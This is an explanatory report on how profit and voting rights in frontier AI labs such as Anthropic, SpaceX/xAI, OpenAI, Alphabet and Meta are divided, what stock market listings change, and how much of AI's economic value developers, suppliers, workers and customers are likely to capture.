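# Who captures the returns of private AI development, and whether listing an AI lab on the stock market limits private power

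## Background: profit rights, voting rights and what a stock market listing changes

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind (which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet) and xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed in February 2026. All of them are in private hands, but anyone with access to the stock market can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and since 2026 in SpaceX and Anthropic. OpenAI has taken a first step toward a listing. If AI earns what its developers hope, the returns (profits, dividends and a higher share price) will go to the owners of these companies. Whether those owners also have a say in what the companies do depends on the kind of shares they hold.

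### A company with ten shares

A share gives its holder rights in a company. Profit rights are a claim on dividends and on the company's value. Voting rights let the holder vote for directors and on major decisions, such as a merger.

Take a company with ten identical shares, worth $1,000 in all. The founder holds six and outside investors hold four. The company earns $100 in a year and pays it all out, so the founder gets $60 and the investors get $40. In any vote the founder wins by six to four. (A fast-growing company would more likely keep the $100 and spend it on growth, in which case the owners' return comes through the share price.)

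Now the company needs cash and sells ten new shares to the public at $100 each. It then has twenty shares and is worth $2,000, the old $1,000 plus the new money. The founder's stake has fallen from 60% to 30%, which investors call dilution. At a fair price, dilution does not lose the founder money, though people often think it does, because six shares at $100 are still worth $600. If the company had sold the new shares at $50, it would be worth $1,500, or $75 a share, and the founder would have lost $150 to the new shareholders. Even at a fair price, the founder loses the majority, with only six of the twenty votes.

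A company dilutes its existing shareholders only when it issues new shares. When a shareholder sells existing shares, the total number of shares stays the same and the company receives nothing. A stock market debut can include both kinds of sale. Anthropic (2026) reported that about 98% of the shares offered in its debut were new.

### Share classes

A founder can raise money from the public and keep most of the votes by having the company create two share classes. Shares in the same class have the same profit and voting rights, but these rights can differ between classes. Suppose that before the sale the founder's six shares become Class B, with ten votes each, while the investors' four shares and the ten new ones are Class A, with one vote each. All twenty shares have equal profit rights. The founder still has 30% of the profits, but now has 60 of the 74 votes, or 81%.

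The arithmetic generalises. If a founder holds a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with *m* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's part of the vote is

*mf* / (*mf* + 1 − *f*),

which passes one half as soon as *f* exceeds 1/(*m* + 1). With ten votes a share, a little over 9% of the company is enough for a majority. With twenty, a little under 5% will do. The company in the example could go on issuing Class A shares until it had 65 shares in all, and the founder would still win every vote, by 60 to 59.

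Fortune (2026) reported in February that founders and insiders at American technology companies typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share, and named Meta and Alphabet among the companies with such structures. At SpaceX the ratio is ten to one. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the public offering. His share of the equity is much smaller. An investor letter that Fortune (2026) covered in May, before the terms were final, put it at 42%.

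A company can also separate profit rights from voting rights entirely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes shares that carry votes and no profit rights, and others that carry full profit rights and no votes except where the law requires them. Alphabet also has a class of shares without votes. It invited only holders of Class A and Class B shares to vote at its annual meeting in June (Alphabet, 2026), although its Class C shares trade on the same exchange as its Class A shares. The percentage of a company that someone "owns" is therefore incomplete without their percentage of the votes.

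Few companies used to go public with unequal share classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries, the proportion was 41% that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

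Founders defend unequal voting rights as a way to protect long-term plans from impatient shareholders. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds, foundations and other large investors, has opposed them since 1985 under the slogan "one share, one vote". In an open letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it argued that unequal votes entrench managers and reduce a company's value over the longer term. It asked SpaceX for a single class of shares or, failing that, a "sunset" clause that would make all votes equal within about seven years. Ritter's figures fit poorly with the claim about value, at least over short periods. Technology companies with two classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But three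 years is too short to test a claim about the longer term, and the figures may partly reflect the fact that companies investors are especially eager to own can sell them shares with weak votes. High returns are also little evidence that managers are accountable, which is the association's other concern.

### Directors, controllers and public benefit corporations

Shareholders control a company indirectly, by electing a board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers for the company in law. A controller is anyone who commands most of the shareholder votes or has the right to choose most of the directors regardless of what other shareholders want. Musk has both powers at SpaceX, because the Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves and he holds most of them.

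A controller can be an organization rather than an individual. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) explains that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business that grew out of it. At Anthropic, a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors.

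Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. In an ordinary company, directors serve the shareholders' financial interests. In a public benefit corporation, they must balance those interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form does not give the people affected votes or dividends, and under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests. The word "public" does not refer to the stock market or the state.

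### How a company lists

In a public listing, a stock exchange admits a company's shares, and anyone with access to that market can buy them. Most companies list through an initial public offering, or IPO, the first sale of shares to the general public. The American procedure is as follows, with dates from 2026.

1. The company sends a draft registration statement, on a document called Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. It can do so in confidence. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June. The regulator reviews the draft before outsiders see the company's finances, and the company remains free to drop the plan.
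2. The company files the document openly. Its core is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. Anthropic's appeared on 26 October with the price and the number of shares still blank.
3. Managers and bankers present the company to large investors in what the trade calls a roadshow. SpaceX began its own on 4 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
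4. The SEC declares the registration effective, and the company and its banks set a final price. SpaceX reached both points on 11 June, at $135 a share, the figure in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).
5. Trading starts, and a few days later the sale closes: buyers receive their shares and the company its money. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives 12 June as the first day of trading, on the Nasdaq exchange, and 15 June as the closing, with about $85.7 billion raised before costs.
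6. For some months insiders and early investors may not sell, under agreements known as lock-ups. The usual term is 180 days. Musk accepted 366, while many other SpaceX holders could sell in stages well before day 180, an arrangement to which the Council of Institutional Investors objected.

The SEC has a limited role in a stock market listing. When it declares a company's registration effective, it allows the sale to go ahead without judging whether the shares are a good investment. Every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the securities. The SEC also does not require a company to give its new shareholders equal votes.

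A listing changes three things for the company and its owners. The public can buy shares, where previously only invited investors could. The company must regularly publish its accounts and main risks. The shares also get a market price, and early holders can sell at that price once the lock-up ends.

Nasdaq also normally requires listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board, and to have independent directors handle nominations and executive pay. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, may opt out of these requirements. SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies, and SpaceX told investors it intended to use the exemptions.

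### Two meanings of "public ownership"

In finance, a "public company" is one whose shares trade on an exchange. In politics, "public ownership" usually means that the state owns something on behalf of its citizens, such as a municipal waterworks. Alphabet is a public company but is not under public ownership in this sense. The rest of this report uses "public listing" for the financial meaning and "state ownership" for the political one.

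A listed company can also be state-owned. The Norwegian state holds about two thirds of the shares in the oil company Equinor, which trade in Oslo and New York. Other public bodies can buy shares in a listed company like any other investor. The members of the Council of Institutional Investors include public pension funds with more than 15 million participants. When a teachers' pension fund buys stock in an AI company, a public body owns the stock, but the gains go only to teachers who have earned a pension.

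The difference between profit rights and voting rights matters when someone proposes to "let the public own AI". A stock market listing lets people buy shares if they have savings to spare. State ownership can give every citizen a stake, including those with no savings, but officials control the votes that come with the shares.

### Wealth, control and wider power

The owners of an AI lab may hold three different things: wealth, which is what their profit rights are worth; control of the company, through votes or the right to choose directors; and power over other people, through what the company's AI can do.

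Suppose the ten-share company makes an AI system that most of a country's hospitals depend on. Whoever controls the company sets the price and decides which customers to cut off, what the system will refuse to do, and who gets exceptions. The same person might lend the system to a political ally for surveillance or propaganda. These decisions affect patients and voters, even those who own no shares. Power concentration usually means that a small group can make decisions that bind or harm others, and nobody has an effective way to stop it.

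Each of the three can exist without the others. A saver with SpaceX Class A shares has some wealth and practically no control. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its board, but the share that lets them do so pays them nothing. A thief who copied a lab's most capable model, or a government that could order the lab to hand it over, would gain power over others without holding any stock.

The central question is whether spreading the wealth also spreads control and wider power. This question applies to stock market listings, to open global investment (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to let investors worldwide buy into the companies that build advanced AI), and to plans to share the gains through taxes or state-held shares.

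There are reasonable grounds to hope that a stock market listing limits private power. If each share carries one vote, an owner who sells most of the shares gives up most of the votes. A company with a million owners and published accounts also has more people watching it, some of whom have money at stake and access to lawyers. But the share classes described above can let a founder sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* includes a shareholder proposal that asked Meta's board to phase out unequal voting. According to the proposal, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61% of the votes, so he can defeat such a proposal alone.

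Even if every share carried an equal vote, investors with more shares would have more votes. A large fund could outvote a million small savers, and people who own no shares would have no vote. Shareholders also may not want the company to restrain its use of power. If the company could charge the hospitals double because they had no other supplier, all its owners would gain, however many there were.

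### Where the main labs stood in December 2026

OpenAI's position on when to list has changed several times. On 8 June 2026 it disclosed its confidential filing in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), and said it had not settled on a date because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the most specific date, the first half of 2027, but cites no source for it.

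Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept raising money privately. EconoTimes reported that it is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger round. A lab can evidently seek that much without listing its shares, but only from the investors it approaches.

| Company | AI lab | Stock market status, December 2026 | Votes on the shares the public can buy |
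|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Listed since 2004, as Google | One per Class A share, none per Class C share |
| Meta | In-house | Listed since 2012, as Facebook | One per Class A share |
| SpaceX | xAI | Listed since 12 June 2026 | One per Class A share; Class B shares have ten |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | One per Class A share, but never a majority in total |
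| OpenAI | OpenAI | Not listed; confidential filing disclosed 8 June 2026 | No shares on public sale |

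## Estimating how much of AI's value the developers keep

A lab's owners receive only part of the value its AI creates. Customers usually pay less than the AI is worth to them and keep the difference. Businesses that use AI in their own services keep some of the gain as profit, and their workers may end up better or worse off. The lab also pays suppliers of chips and computing, and governments tax most of these incomes.

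### Dividing $100 of value

The value of an AI system is how much better off people are with it than without it. Suppose an accountancy firm uses AI to prepare a batch of tax returns. The firm saves staff time worth $80, which the staff spend on other paid work. Its clients get their returns sooner, which is worth $20 to them, so the AI has created $100 of value in total.

If several labs sell similar systems, competition might bring the price for the batch down to $20. The lab spends $10 of that on computing and $5 on staff and other costs, leaving a $5 profit. The accountancy firm is $60 better off after paying the lab, but it has competitors too, so it cuts its fees by $45. It also pays its staff $5 more and keeps $10 as profit. The clients gain $65 from the $45 fee cut and the $20 benefit of speed. A 20% tax on both companies' profits raises $3.

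Now suppose only one lab sells such a system. It can charge $70, and the firm will still buy, because it saves $10. The lab's costs have not changed, so its profit rises from $5 to $55.

However, competition among labs does not guarantee a low price. If competing labs all need chips from one seller, that seller can raise their computing cost from $10 to $60. The labs then charge $70 and still make only $5.

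| Who receives the $100 | Several labs | One lab | Several labs, one chip seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | $65 | $22 | $22 |
| Accountancy firm's workers | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Accountancy firm's owners, after tax | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Suppliers of chips and computing | $10 | $10 | $60 |
| Lab's staff and other costs | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Lab's owners, after tax | $4 | $44 | $4 |
| Government, from the tax on the two companies' profits | $3 | $12 | $2 |

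Clients do as badly with a single lab as with a single chip seller, so a high price for AI is weak evidence that the labs are getting rich. Consumer surplus is the value users get beyond what they pay. Economic rent is profit above what is needed to attract capital and effort. If a profit of $5 is just enough to keep the lab's investors, the single lab earns a rent of $50.

The table shows payments, not gains. A computing supplier that receives $10 has to spend some of it on electricity and equipment. The table also leaves out customers who stop buying when the price rises. A firm that would save only $40 would use the AI at $20 but not at $70, so a single seller reduces the total gains across the market as well as taking a larger share of them. Workers' losses are missing too. If the firm in the table dismissed an accountant who then earned $30 less elsewhere, workers as a group would be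 $25 worse off, and the AI would have created $70 of value instead of $100. The table would not include that $30 loss because no invoice would record it.

The owners' share before tax is the product of two ratios:

*owners' share = (revenue ÷ value created) × (profit ÷ revenue)*

The share of value that developers keep is 20% × 25%, or 5%, with several labs and 70% × 79%, or 55%, with one lab. A company's accounts show its profit margin but not the value created, which researchers have to estimate from savings, surveys or experiments. A common mistake is to treat revenue as the value created, or to assume that all revenue belongs to the owners.

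### Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, which he named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits firms make by capturing some of the returns from innovation. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that consumers received most of the benefit.

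Nordhaus's method uses what happens to prices when production becomes cheaper. If rivals copy an innovation immediately, prices fall as much as costs and buyers get the whole gain. If the innovator can keep rivals out, prices fall less and profits rise. He therefore compared productivity growth with profits beyond an ordinary return on capital. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7% of the gain, and judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up.

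A simplified version of the calculation takes one line. Say an innovation is worth $1 a year to society indefinitely, and the innovator's part starts at *a* and fades at rate *d*. With a discount rate of *r*, which makes later money count for less, the innovator's share of the total is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*).

With *r* at about 9%, Nordhaus's two figures give 2.2%. Changing them shows how much the answer depends on each.

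| Initial share (*a*) | Yearly fade (*d*) | Share over the innovation's life |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

AI labs might start with a larger share than 7%, because they can sell access to a model without giving customers a copy, whereas a competitor can buy a new machine and take it apart. Their share may also shrink faster, because rival labs have often matched a leading model within months. But a lab that keeps replacing its best model could keep an advantage even though rivals soon match each one.

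Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is an average over a whole economy, including innovations that earned their inventors nothing, so a few companies could keep far more. It also covers all innovators, so a fair comparison for AI would add the excess profits of chip designers to those of the labs. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that developers will automatically keep most of AI's value, but it is a weak forecast for a particular lab.

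### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's 2026 filings are the most useful public evidence on a frontier lab's margins because AI is the company's whole business. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX combine AI with advertising, rocket or satellite businesses, and OpenAI's filing is still confidential.

Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Its finances then improved quickly. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on them, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The table combines quarterly figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026),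 and the investment research site Sacra.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

For every $100 of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 on computing and infrastructure and $45 on everything else, which left a loss of about $3. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones.

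The adjusted margin of 15% excludes stock-based pay and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It therefore overstates what shareholders keep, since giving new shares to employees dilutes everyone else. But the operating loss may understate how profitable the existing models are. Sacra warns that computing costs cover more than answering customers' requests, so they do not show the gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that margin at about 44% for the second quarter, based on computing data.

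If customers get $5 of value for every $1 they pay and the adjusted margin is 15%, the formula gives the owners 3% of the value, close to Nordhaus's average. The five-to-one ratio is an assumption, but on the unadjusted third-quarter figures the owners' share is negative at any ratio.

### Nearly $900 billion for suppliers

Most of Anthropic's future spending will go to companies that supply computing. In an amended filing of 10 November, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, although revenue grew by 47% in that quarter.

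Some of the contracts are much firmer than others. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it uses less capacity than expected. Its agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be terminated. The total also excludes some payments, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) put at $150 billion to $175 billion.

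The suppliers' profit will be less than $900 billion, because they have to build data centres, buy chips and pay for power, and Anthropic could run out of money before it has paid them. But the contracts give suppliers a claim that comes before the shareholders'. Some suppliers also own Anthropic shares, so they can gain from both the contracts and the shares.

Anthropic's customers have made no similar promises. They can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. This makes the owners' share volatile. For example, a lab with $100 of revenue, $58 of committed computing costs and $27 of other fixed costs makes a profit of $15. If revenue falls by 20%, the lab loses $5. If revenue rises by 20% and the lab can serve the extra demand with the computing it already has, profit more than doubles to $35. The suppliers receive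 $58 in each case, provided the lab stays solvent.

### Why a high valuation is not profit already earned

Anthropic listed at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, according to the analyst Nick Patience. Yet it had made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. The valuation is investors' estimate of what future profits are worth today, not money Anthropic has already taken from the economy. Adding it to expected profits therefore counts the same money twice.

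An investor who pays $1.5 trillion for a company that never grows would need it to make $120 billion of annual profit to earn 8% a year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year, so by this rough measure, buyers of its shares are betting on enormous growth. PitchBook calculated in more detail that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the gross margin were below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

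An early investor who sells shares at a high price makes a real gain, but the money comes from the next investor, not from people who use AI. If the expected profits never arrive, the next investor bears the loss.

Nordhaus blamed the technology stock bubble of the 1990s on what he called the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would grow rich only while nobody else could do it. Once others learned the method, gold would become cheap. In the same way, investors can be right that a technology will be enormously valuable and still pay too much for the companies that make it.

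About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and of other financing instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it might owe to its lenders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though Anthropic didn't spend the money.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

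Whether the labs' future profits justify such valuations depends largely on how much competition they face. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two could. If *C* is the cost of producing a quantity, then for any way of dividing output *Q* into *Q*₁ and *Q*₂,

*C*(*Q*) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

Railways are the usual example, because a second track between two towns costs a lot and adds little. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. Training a leading model is expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. A lab with a popular model also collects more user data, which it can use to improve the model and attract still more users.

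Goldstein and Salib (2026) replied in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training a leading model at around $1 billion and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion, which leaves room for several firms. Running the models for customers cost perhaps $5 billion. A railway track costs about the same whether it carries ten trains or a hundred, but a lab's computing bill grows with its sales, so a large lab has less of a cost advantage over a smaller one.

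Goldstein and Salib also argued that it is much cheaper to follow the leader than to lead. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with the computing used in training, so a developer that accepts a slightly weaker model can avoid most of the cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its stronger V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, but later imitators do not have to repeat that research.

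They observed that labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and reliable ways of checking the answers than on data from a large number of users.

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year and four AI labs each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds the labs' profit margins to 1%, about what American grocery stores earn, so each makes $100 billion in profit. Their combined profits equal about 0.06% of world output, and nearly all the gains go to others. However, Goldstein and Salib warn that a dominant company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chip manufacturer, could capture those gains.

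Some evidence suggests that margins are thin. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, some observers in 2024 thought that leading labs were barely covering the cost of serving their customers. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for GPT-5 in August 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, new prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. Its total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, evidently because demand grew faster than competition lowered prices.

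In December 2025, the economics blogger Noah Smith wondered whether AI would become a vital business with low margins, like solar power or airlines. He returned to the question in April 2026, after coding agents had driven up Anthropic's revenue, in the Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*.

### How labs could still earn large rents

A lab can earn large rents without being a monopoly, because three or four labs with slightly different products could all charge well above cost. Goldstein and Salib cite the fact that some customers prefer Claude and others ChatGPT as evidence against monopoly, but customers with a strong preference are also less likely to leave over price. Goldstein and Salib accept that leading labs may earn unusually high profits until followers catch up, and consider this a useful reward for innovation.

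Scale could keep the followers from catching up. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which a firm with more computing builds better models, attracts more customers and uses their money to buy more computing. Korinek and Vipra warn of "market tipping", in which one firm's early lead grows until it dominates. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, by contrast, treats training as a one-time expense and holds that a competitor can do the same later for less. Korinek and Vipra also examine vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production, as Google does by designing chips, running data centres and building models. In the chip market, though, Google's chips add competition by giving Nvidia a rival.

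A shortage of computing capacity can keep prices high even among close rivals. A lab has little reason to cut prices if it cannot serve the customers it already has, and its competitors cannot take those customers if they are short of capacity too. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

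But the owners of scarce computing capacity can raise their prices too. In the third quarter Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the higher cost. So at least part of the gain from scarcity was going to suppliers. Anthropic's long-term contracts should give it cheaper capacity, which would help its margins if demand holds up. If demand weakens, the same contracts will leave it paying for computers it does not need.

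The strongest reason to expect larger rents is that AI can speed up its own development. Goldstein and Salib expect followers to stay around six months behind. If a lab's best model makes its researchers several times faster, a six-month lead could become a far larger difference in ability. The lab could also keep the model to itself, so that competitors could neither study its answers nor use it in their own research. Customers with valuable problems that no other model could solve would then pay much more than the cost of serving them. But followers would have AI researchers too, and a lab that earns money by selling access must eventually let outsiders use its models.

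Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% is well above the 1% in Goldstein and Salib's scenario and far below the 79% margin of the single lab in the tax example. So far, suppliers have received the largest payments. That could change quickly if one lab gained a lasting lead, so the figures for 2026 are better evidence about present competition than about who will earn the most from much more capable AI.

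### If AI replaces most labour

Even if competition kept the labs' profit margins low, AI could move a large part of income from workers to owners of capital. The labour share is the part of national income that people earn from work. The rest is mostly the return on capital such as buildings, machines and computers. If computers and robots did most jobs, the labour share would probably fall, and people's incomes would depend mainly on the capital they owned.

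How capital accumulation changes labour's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. When it is below one, additional machines are of little use without people to work with them, so workers become scarce relative to machines and labour's share rises. When it is above one, additional machines remain useful without more workers, and capital's share rises. At one, the shares do not change.

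In a standard model of production, with capital *K*, labour *L* and elasticity *σ*, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share changes in proportion to

(*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and labour with 60%, and the amount of capital per worker then grows tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share afterwards | Labour's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
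| 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| Perfect substitutes | 87% | 13% |

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. With an elasticity of two, total output in this example grows to about three and a half times its original level, while wages rise by about 87%, so workers are better off but receive a much smaller share of output. However, wages can fall if AI takes over people's tasks faster than new tasks appear.

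In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish two ways AI can increase inequality. Innovators may earn large profits, and AI may change what everyone else can earn, for example by reducing the demand for labour and raising the value of land. More competition between labs reduces the innovators' profits but does not restore workers' wages. Korinek and Stiglitz show that everyone could gain from AI if the winners compensated the losers, but markets alone do not produce such payments. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews later models, including one by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise, stagnate or collapse depending on how automation proceeds.

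The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the argument further in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The economist Thomas Piketty had warned that wealth tends to become more concentrated over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel thought this described the past poorly, because more capital had made workers more valuable and raised their wages. But they argued that it could become accurate once machines can fully replace workers. People without capital would then have no scarce labour to sell, and large fortunes could keep growing faster than small ones. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. They concluded that only heavy taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

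Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that forecasts of who will own the most shares in a century assume too much, because machines able to do all human work might not leave humans in control and existing property rights might not survive. In that case, such forecasts are of little use.

The forecast is also uncertain on economic grounds. Most estimates of the elasticity from past data are below one. Trammell and Patel can answer that past data are a weak guide because earlier machines could not do everything a worker does, but their case then depends on how completely AI replaces people. Customers may keep paying for human teachers, carers or performers even when machines could do the work, which would preserve some income from labour. A high capital share also keeps increasing concentration only if the largest owners continue to save more or earn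 more than others, and heirs can divide a fortune, spend it or give it away.

Capital's share of income also differs from the labs' share. If AI did most work and the labs competed fiercely, much of the income could go to the owners of data centres, power stations, chip factories and land. An investor who owned only shares in AI labs might then do worse than one who owned a little of everything, and a household with no investments would depend on whatever wages remained or on payments from the state.

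## Finding who is entitled to a listed lab's profits

A listed lab has to disclose only some of its owners. Readers have to work out the rest themselves, and can easily make mistakes because different documents measure stakes against different totals.

### Drawing up the list of owners

1. Start from the final prospectus. In the United States this is Form 424B4, which a company files once it has set the price. Earlier versions go out of date. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, its filings put Google's coming stake at 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The final prospectus has 13.4%.
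2. Keep only the share classes with profit rights. At Anthropic, Class A (the shares on public sale) and Class N (held mainly by business partners) have the same claim on profits. Classes F, T and E carry votes but no profits, so they don't belong on this list.
3. Choose a total. Outstanding shares are those the company has already issued. Fully diluted shares also include those it may have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options or to holders of convertible notes.
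4. Read the table of principal stockholders. It covers directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and large holders of non-voting shares may appear elsewhere in the document.
5. Subtract the named holders from the total. The remainder belongs to staff and smaller investors, whom the company does not have to name.

The table of principal stockholders reports "beneficial ownership", a legal term for shares that a person can vote or sell, or could acquire within 60 days. A beneficial owner is not necessarily entitled to the profits from those shares. If a venture capitalist sits on the board, the table may list all of their fund's shares in the lab under their name, although most of the gains will go to the fund's clients. The same shares can also appear under two names.

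### Anthropic's owners

Anthropic's listing combined two sales, which closed on 20 November 2026. In the public offering, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold got the rest. Some reports give a total of about $81 billion because they count only the 980 million shares in the original offer. The banks running the sale also had an option on another 147 million shares, which they used in full, according to Anthropic (2026).

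In the second sale, seven technology companies bought 313 million Class N shares at the same price, for about $26 billion. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves about $2.5 billion for Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together. Zinner points out that Google's and AMD's purchases count against financing they had already promised Anthropic. So $12.5 billion of the $26 billion was money Anthropic might have received later anyway. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

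The public bought 6.2% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares, or a little over 8% of its outstanding shares. At $83 a share, a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18.1 billion shares, of which the public bought 1.127 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives Amazon's stake as 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6%, which implies only about 13.3 billion outstanding shares.

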